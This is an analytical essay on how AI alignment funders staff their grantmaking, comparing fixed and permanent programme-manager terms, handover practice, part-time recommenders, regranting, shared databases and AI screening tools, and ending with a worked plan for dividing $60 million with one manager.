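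Permanent contracts haven't so far let anyone at Coefficient control technical grants for that long. The people in charge have changed several times since 2021, and the funder's priorities changed with them. The fear of lasting control applies more to the senior people and donors who choose the managers, and fixed terms for junior specialists don't limit their influence. A funder can also give rejected researchers a second review without dismissing anybody, by having managers swap some of their fields every few years or review a sample of each other's rejections.

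### How many managers a funder can keep

The heaviest cost of short terms is that the funder must keep replacing people who were hard to find. For a team of steady size:

managers in post = suitable hires per year × average years served

A funder that finds two suitable people a year can sustain six managers on three-year terms, or twelve on six-year terms. Each manager also needs time to learn the job and to hand it over. If training and handover take six months each, and the manager makes no useful grants during either, a three-year term has two productive years and a six-year term has five.

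| | Three-year terms | Six-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in post | 6 | 12 |
| Productive years per manager | 2 | 5 |
| Equivalent number of fully productive managers | 4 | 10 |

Doubling the term therefore multiplies output by two and a half. At $30 million a year for each productive manager, the first team grants $120 million and the second $300 million. Assuming that newcomers and departing managers produce nothing is harsh, since newcomers help with other people's grants. If both groups work at half their normal rate, the figures in the last row become 5 and 11, and the longer term still more than doubles output.

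A funder that starts with no managers has six after three years under either rule, and the teams differ only after that. Someone confident that the important decisions in AI will all be made before 2030 can largely ignore the length of the term, apart from the months that handovers take up.

To keep its AI grant staff at 43, Coefficient would need to hire about 14 people a year if they stayed three years on average, or about seven if they stayed six, before any growth. DARPA's roughly 100 managers serve about four years each, so it has to replace about 25 a year, but it can recruit from all of American science and engineering, while Coefficient has to find its specialists in a far smaller field.

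One objection to this calculation is that removing the limit doesn't make anyone stay. If most of Coefficient's technical grantmakers move on within three years anyway, it would lose few people to a three-year limit. But those few would be the ones who wanted to stay, and they are probably the ones the job suits best.

ARPA-H's experience shows how much work it takes to replace programme managers. Applicants who pass the first screening spend two to three months in interviews. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024) examined the agency's hiring up to July 2024, when it had 118 staff, 66 of them scientific, including 15 programme managers. Officials complained that there were few suitable people and that the private sector paid more. Yet the agency had no process for working out which skills it would need, when it would need them or where to find them. When GAO asked for its workforce plan, officials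 provided a general strategy document that set goals without explaining how to reach them. They intended to write a proper plan once the health department had approved a reorganisation, but GAO told them not to wait.

GAO also found that ten of the 66 scientific staff had received a recruitment payment or a higher starting rate of pay, and that nobody had checked whether such incentives worked. It recommended a planning process, an analysis of data on the scientific staff to see whether recruitment was reaching the right people, and a review of the pay incentives. ARPA-H agreed with all three recommendations in 2024, but GAO still listed them all as open in September 2026.

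GAO did not study whether fixed terms had caused any of these difficulties, and a young agency might have had no plan even with permanent posts. But having no plan is riskier when terms are fixed. The first appointments of those 15 managers all run out by July 2027, and the White House hiring order has stopped ARPA-H from reviewing applications for new managers. It can renew the current managers' appointments once. If AI share prices fell, an alignment funder could likewise face a hiring freeze with three contracts about to end.

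### Forms in between

A renewable term keeps some of the benefits of a fixed term with less recruiting. If 60% of managers on a three-year term renew for another three, the average service is 4.8 years, and two hires a year sustain nine or ten managers instead of six. The timing of the renewal decision matters more than the exact length of the term. Fisher's *Become an ARIA Programme Director* sets out the timetable for ARIA's latest recruitment round, which began in August 2026 for a start in May 2027. A funder that recruits this slowly has to decide on a renewal about a year before the term ends. With a two-year term, it would have to judge an alignment manager after 12 months, when hardly any of their grants have produced results. A three-year term allows 24 months, which is still early but long enough to fairly assess the manager's reasoning and how grantees found them.

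University staff can often come on loan. ARPA-H uses a federal scheme that lets a university assign an employee to the government for a limited period, and the manager, university and agency negotiate what happens to the person's laboratory and existing grants. A foundation could arrange something similar by contract. Borrowing staff from frontier labs would bring back the conflicts of interest that come with owning shares in a lab. Part-time arrangements can also help. ARIA is willing to discuss an 80% post with exceptional candidates, and it accepts applications from pairs who want to direct a programme together, which would let each partner continue some research.

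If several people have fixed terms, the terms should end in different years. ARIA recruits in groups, and its second group of programme directors started in April 2025. Unless ARIA extends their terms, they will all leave around April 2028, less than a year after the third group arrives. ARPA-H hires continuously, so its managers' terms end at different times. In a team of three, start dates a year apart mean that two experienced people are always there when a new one joins.

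A funder can also keep its leaders permanently and rotate the specialists under them. ARIA does a version of this. Its chief executive has a five-year contract, its other executive directors have open-ended contracts, and its programme directors have three-year terms. In March 2026 it had 38.5 full-time-equivalent permanent staff and 29.8 on fixed terms, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Staff turnover, which includes expired contracts, rose from 7.5% to 17.3% in a year.

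Combining fixed-term specialists with permanent leaders suits alignment grants fairly well, because Coefficient already pairs technical specialists with generalists on large grants. If the generalist stays, the grantee still has someone at the funder who remembers what the previous specialist agreed to. However, permanent leaders may keep choosing specialists who think as they do.

For most alignment funders a permanent contract is the better default, because suitable people are scarce. A fixed term makes sense for a researcher who wants one, for a programme that itself has an end date, or for a funder with more strong candidates than posts. The main advantage of a fixed term is knowing when someone will leave. A funder with permanent staff could get the same advantage by paying 10% of salary to any manager who gives six months' notice and completes a proper handover. On a salary of $320,000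 that costs $32,000, which is small compared with the harm of a year without anyone in charge.

### Handing over

ARIA did several things right with Safeguarded AI. It told the teams building the tools that their contracts, money and objectives would stay the same, it kept davidad available, and it chose someone the grantees already knew. When ARIA's founding chief executive stepped down in February 2026, ARIA paid him to advise Fisher, who had just taken over, until the end of the month.

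Few alignment funders will have a deputy as well prepared as Ammann, so the departing manager has to write more down. The file should contain:

- for each current grant, why the funder made it, what would count as failure, when the money runs out and what the manager has said about renewal, including anything said only in conversation;
- doubts about grantees that never reached the official write-up, and whether the grantee has heard them;
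- recent rejections, with the real reason for each and a note of anyone the manager encouraged to apply again;
- the people whose advice the manager relied on, what each is good at judging and whom each tends to overpraise;
- projects the manager was trying to start, who might lead them and how far the talks had got;
- the assumptions behind the programme, and what evidence would make the manager abandon them;
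- conflicts of interest, confidential information and the conditions under which people shared it.

At two hours per grant, a manager with 40 current grants needs two weeks to write the handover file. Managers can easily put this off until their last week, when they are tired and will write a paragraph about each grantee and leave out the awkward parts. Updating the file every quarter avoids this rush and also protects the funder if the manager resigns suddenly. Some of the contents would be hurtful or damaging if they leaked, so only the successor and one senior colleague should be able to read the whole file.

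Six months of overlap is enough for an orderly handover. In the first two months, the new manager reads the file and joins calls with grantees while the old manager still makes the decisions. In the next two they decide together, and the new manager should lead at least one renewal whose outcome is uncertain. In the last two the new manager decides and the old manager answers questions. If each earns $320,000 a year, the overlap costs an extra $160,000, about half a per cent of $30 million in grants. If no successor has arrived, a named colleague has to take over the current grants, with authority to approve payments and small changes.

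The new manager should honour existing commitments but be free to change anything once they end. Grantees need to know this early, along with the date by which the new manager will tell them about renewals, because a group that expects to lose its funding will start losing staff. If the old manager stays on as an adviser, it should be for a fixed few months and without a vote. Otherwise researchers who dislike the new manager's decisions will appeal to the old one.

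Before the old manager leaves, the successor should ring the ten largest grantees and ask what they believe the funder has promised them. The old manager can then explain any answers that differ from the file.

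## Spreading the work when full-time managers cannot be hired

A funder that cannot fill a programme manager post can still cover some of the work in other ways, though each leaves gaps. Researchers who would never leave their jobs may agree to judge proposals for a few weeks a year, and a well-run grantee can often spend much more money without much more supervision.

| Arrangement | What it mainly supplies | What the funder still has to find |
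|---|---|---|
| Part-time recommenders and fund managers | Technical judgement, some contacts | Someone to steer grantees and follow them from year to year |
| Regranting by researchers | Technical judgement in their own fields, close contacts | Funding experience, and a check on conflicts of interest |
| Separate project designers | Technical judgement about what is missing | Contacts who could lead the project, and funding experience |
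| Shared databases | Second-hand contacts and basic facts | Technical judgement and funding experience |
| Larger renewals | More use of the contacts and experience a funder already has | Technical judgement about new work |
| AI tools | Fast reading and some technical judgement | Contacts, and judgement of people |

### Part-time recommenders and fund managers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relies on temporary recommenders for its main grants. By its own count, it organised about $152 million in gifts and grants from 2019 to 2025. Twelve recommenders directed $34.33 million of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share that went to AI at 86%.

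The "S" in S-process stands for simulation. The steps below draw on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and on recommenders' accounts of how the process works in practice.

1. Applicants ask for a speculation grant, a quick grant from one of about 40 part-time "speculators" with budgets of their own. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* notes that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won one.
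2. The funders choose four to twelve recommenders, who declare their conflicts of interest and skim the applications.
3. For each applicant they study, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
4. The recommenders meet several times to argue about their biggest disagreements, and revise their curves.
5. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each.
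6. Software simulates the result. Each recommender in turn gives $1,000 to the applicant for whom the next dollar seems most valuable, until the money runs out. The funder can then adjust the amounts.

In the simplest version, the curve is a straight line:

value of the next dollar = *v* × (1 − *x* / *m*)

Here *v* is the value of the first dollar, *x* is what the applicant has received so far, and *m* is the amount beyond which more money would be useless. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. Group A has a *v* of 10 and an *m* of $400,000, and group B has a *v* of 6 and an *m* of $300,000. Group A gets the first $160,000, at which point its next dollar is worth 6, the same as B's first. They share the rest, so A ends up with about $222,000 and B with about $78,000.

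If A persuades the recommender that it could use up to $800,000, its next dollar is still worth more than 6 after it has received the whole $300,000. B then gets nothing, even though A's work is no better than before. An SFF recommender who described the process in 2021 advised applicants to ask for a lot of money for roughly this reason.

A project can get funded through this process with only one enthusiastic recommender. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, received $1.6 million, 97% of it from a panel of three recommenders called the Freedom Track. Relying on individual enthusiasm helps unusual work that a committee might pass over, but it also favours the projects that a recommender has most overestimated.

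Part-time recommenders can direct a lot of money per hour worked. If the 12 recommenders of 2025 had each worked the 30 hours that SFF nominally asks for, they would have directed about $95,000 an hour. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he has sometimes spent several times that long. At 90 hours each, the rate would fall to $32,000. Coefficient's three technical investigators directed $157 million in 2025, or about $29,000 an hour if each worked 1,800 hours. The SFF figures exclude the time of its speculators and staff.

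The quality of those hours is in dispute. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the 2026 round complains of buggy software, inexperienced colleagues and applications so long that the recommender probably read none in full. Applicants wait five months for a decision. Nobody is responsible for following a grantee from one year to the next, and recommenders lack much of what professional grantmakers know about each organisation. The author still guesses that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system would with the same budget.

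The head of the company that runs SFF's process disputed several details, saying that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals and that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May for applicants who couldn't wait. But SFF had received only about 120 proposals the year before, so the workload had grown. Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole complaint. Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed SFF positively overall.

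The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers stayed longer than temporary recommenders do and ran the fund themselves, so they gained more funding experience. Their grants averaged about $43,000, a size that large funders find expensive to assess. But a fund that depends on the spare time of people in demand may close when they find a better use for that time, as this one did. A month before its managers decided to close it, the fund was listed as likely to contribute about $2 million to a new funding platform.

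Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's revision of the S-process, lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field and doesn't require them to attend meetings (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Habryka expected evaluators to spend 40 to 50 hours starting up and 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. Funders who already trust an evaluator could decide in two or three hours, while those choosing among evaluators they don't know should allow about ten. The first round was to distribute about $20 million, with recommendations due around 23 October.

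Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. Someone who directs $2 million in 50 hours earns $40,000, or $800 an hour, which should attract people who would never do this work unpaid. The commission also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending money they might otherwise have told the funder to keep.

### Regranting by working researchers

A regrantor gets a budget in advance and chooses grants alone, without waiting for a funding round. Manifund has run the best-documented programme since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant. According to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, regrantors have included Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods.

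In 2023, Hubinger and three others gave $143,000 to a planned six-month project on how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, notes that Hubinger had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about him that a donor could not have learned from public sources. Hoogland's team became a research organisation, Timaeus. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where*, Timaeus won $455,000 from SFF later in 2023 and $3.5 million from Coefficient in 2025, then announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution.

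Manifund treats the $143,000 as a start-up investment and values it at $7.6 million after the merger, more than the total it has ever regranted. That valuation is too high, because Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution also pays for Geoffrey Irving and many others, and Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. Hoogland credits the regrants with letting the team start months earlier and with showing other funders who was backing it. To a funder in a hurry, starting a good research group several months earlier is worth much more than $143,000, though nobody can estimate its value reliably.

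Regrantors can also fund projects too small for other funders to notice. Joel Becker met Rob Long, a specialist in AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask AI labs for the desk and model access he needed. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

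These successes come from a list Manifund made to raise money, and most of the 331 grants aren't on it. An updated survey of AI safety research was a more ordinary result. Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave it $9,000, and publicity from Manifund brought in another $5,000 from Coefficient. The survey was published but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition, and Nanda was less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant.

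Regranting fails in two main ways. First, a harmful project has many chances to be funded, because each regrantor judges it independently. If each of 20 regrantors has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The funder should keep a veto for serious harm and let the regrantors judge which projects are promising. Second, regrantors fund people close to them. Hubinger was one of three regrantors who together gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023, and Apollo has since tested models for his employer, Anthropic. Manifund publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons, which helps outsiders spot such connections but doesn't prevent them.

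The critic says many of the ten people he recommended to Coefficient would accept a regranting budget. Ten budgets of $300,000 would cost $3 million, about 0.3% of what Coefficient expects to give this year. At that price, Coefficient could fund them without agreeing with him about which research matters. It could publish the grants, have its own staff and the critic's allies score them after two years, and renew the budgets that both sides thought well spent.

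Coefficient has already done something similar. Resolution's funding includes a small regranting budget, which its researchers plan to spend on alignment work elsewhere and on shared services for the field, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. But one organisation's researchers will probably share many blind spots, so this is a weaker remedy than ten separate budgets.

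### Separating the project from the person who leads it

In an ordinary application, one person has to find a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and show that they can run it. Someone who is good at the first two may be a poor manager, and a capable founder may not know what alignment research lacks.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lets people submit plans to its Launch Sequence for projects they don't intend to lead. The institute develops the best plans into concrete proposals, publishes them, introduces them to funders and helps to find a leader. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for an idea it uses. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit run by Evan Miyazono, wants to make the same work a full-time job for "field strategists", who would look for problems that no organisation is responsible for and plan how someone could tackle them.

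Neither distributes large grants itself, so how much money they move depends on whether funders take up the plans. The design stage is cheap, at $200,000 in fees for twenty published proposals, and one $3 million project that would not otherwise exist could justify that. Finding someone to lead the project is harder. Good founders usually have their own ideas, and someone hired to carry out a stranger's plan may abandon it at the first setback. The plan's author should therefore stay on as a paid adviser for the first six months, and the funder should let the founder change the plan before they sign anything.

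This arrangement suits a funder whose manager has many contacts but knows only one part of alignment research. It does little to help a funder that has more good ideas than founders to pursue them, which seems to be Coefficient's position.

### Shared databases

Every funder that considers a small research group has to find out who runs it, how long its money will last and who else has turned it down. The database grantmaking.ai is meant to collect these facts once, in public profiles that the groups keep up to date, alongside reviewers' picks and the reasons for them. Its backers planned to test it with $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each, made with Manifund, and to distribute about $1 million a month if the test went well.

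A database like this saves the most time on facts that nobody minds publishing. A referee who thinks a founder is dishonest will not say so in a public profile, and reviewers who can see each other's endorsements may start to copy them. New donors would then mistake a long list of praise for independent judgement.

Funders can also share the work of choosing grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its recommenders would have made with a bigger budget. Another funder could pay for some of these after a few phone calls. A reader of Muehlhauser's post wanted Coefficient to tell SFF privately why it had not given certain organisations more money. Recommenders could then tell a group waiting in Coefficient's queue from one that Coefficient had doubts about. This would take Coefficient's staff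 a few minutes per applicant.

### Larger renewals

The quickest way to spend more with few staff is to give more to organisations that have done well. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also encouraged grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries.

Renewals need less investigation per dollar because the funder already knows the people. They can still go badly wrong, since a lab with 20 excellent researchers may hire 40 weaker ones if its funding triples. Resolution's grant partly addresses this risk by committing $108 million at the start and making another $52 million depend on hiring and computing needs. A funder with one manager could likewise set conditions in advance and release a second payment when the grantee meets them, which would avoid a new investigation halfway through.

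Renewing existing grants does not help in fields where no proven organisation exists. A funder that relies on renewals for several years will have a portfolio that reflects what looked promising when it last had enough staff.

### AI tools for sorting and checking proposals

SFF's recommenders used AI heavily in 2026. Mowshowitz found that the tools helped a lot and improved during the round. *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that recommenders often engaged with AI summaries instead of the applications themselves, and that shorter applications that people actually read would have been better. On Lightcone Commons, staff give each new application star ratings, a detector scores the text for signs of AI writing, and evaluators get a generous budget for AI tools.

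None of these accounts includes an error rate. Manifund came closest to a test when it asked Claude to rank Manifund's past regrants, then put six of Claude's top eight on its own list of successes. Claude knew how the projects had turned out, so the exercise shows that it can summarise a track record to Manifund's satisfaction but gives no evidence that it could have picked those projects in 2023.

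A funder could run a better test by mixing 30 of its old applications that led to good work with 170 others and counting how many of the 30 the tool rejects. If it rejects none, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 10%. The funder would have to remove names and use recent or unpublished projects, because a model trained on text about Timaeus will recognise its proposal. Even then, the test is biased towards the kind of work the funder used to like.

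Until an AI tool has passed testing, it is safer to use it to add information than to reject applicants. A current model can probably spot a confounded experiment, find earlier work that the applicants missed and check whether the budget adds up. It cannot get a candid account from a former colleague who will speak openly only to someone they trust.

### Whether these methods start anything new

Muehlhauser responds to people who recommend quicker methods that those methods mostly suit proposals that already exist. As far as he knew, SFF made almost all its grants in response to applications. His team was turning to active grantmaking, such as helping to start a credible scorecard for AI companies, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted.

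The record of Manifund's regrantors partly contradicts him. The regrantors gave Timaeus and the interpretability tool Neuronpedia their first funding, and Becker turned Long's uncertainty into a project. These grants depended more on a conversation with the right person than on a formal application. But Apollo already had eight people and about $2 million from other funders, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter Manifund also counts among its successes, was already running part-time.

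More recent grants lean further towards existing groups. In the programme's 2025 cycle, which ran until mid-2026, regrantors gave away $2.0 million. At least $712,000 went to four established organisations: Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure, Apart Research and the makers of AI Digest. Forethought alone got $365,000, after Nanda asked it to apply. Some of the rest helped start new efforts, including $70,000 for a fellowship that trains people to blog about AI and $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney.

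In all these cases, the founder was already there but lacked money, confidence or time. The published record contains no clear case of a regrantor identifying a missing organisation, such as an auditor, and spending three months finding someone to found it. A researcher with a full-time job could hardly do that. So Muehlhauser is right about creating organisations to fill a known gap, but he understates how many new projects begin with a small grant from someone who knows the founder. A funder with one manager should leave the small grants to regrantors and keep the manager's time for searching for founders.

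### Dividing $60 million with one manager

Suppose a funder has $60 million for the year, one capable manager with 1,800 working hours, and several good grantees due for renewal. The hours below are estimates, and a funder should replace them with its own figures after the first few grants.

| Use | Money | Manager's hours | Money per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven renewals averaging $6 million | $42 million | 420 | $100,000 |
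| Twenty regrantors with $200,000 each | $4 million | 200 | $20,000 |
| Four new projects averaging $3 million | $12 million | 800 | $15,000 |
| Reserve for the regrantors' best finds and other funders' unfunded picks | $2 million | 60 | $33,000 |
| Strategy, calls with grantees, administration | – | 320 | – |
| Total | $60 million | 1,800 | |

Each renewal gets 60 hours, enough to read the results, call people who have used the work and set conditions for a second payment. One mistaken renewal would waste more money than the whole regranting programme, so the funder should also pay an outside specialist about $5,000 to review each one, or $35,000 in total.

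Each regrantor takes about ten hours of the manager's time, four to choose them and check references and six to review their grants during the year. Per dollar, this is only slightly less time than active grantmaking takes, but regranting can fund more projects. After a 5% fee to a platform such as Manifund, $3.8 million pays for about 250 grants of the usual size for Manifund's regrantors. The manager would need 1,250 hours to make these grants alone, at five hours each. The regrantors should come from at least five different areas of research, and no more than a third of them from frontier labs.

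A new project takes 200 hours: 50 to identify what is missing, 90 to find a founder, 40 to work out a plan and 20 to agree terms. The manager should start the founder searches in January, even though the renewals look more urgent, because a search can take most of a year and can fail. If the manager knows too little about one of the gaps, a paid outside designer can do the first 50 hours of work.

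By September the manager may have found only two founders and have $6 million left over. If a year's delay reduces the good that money does by a fifth, holding it until next year would lose the equivalent of $1.2 million. Adding it to renewals is better only if the extra dollars would do more than 80% as much good there as next year's new projects. Extra dollars probably wouldn't do that much good for a grantee that has already received all it asked for.
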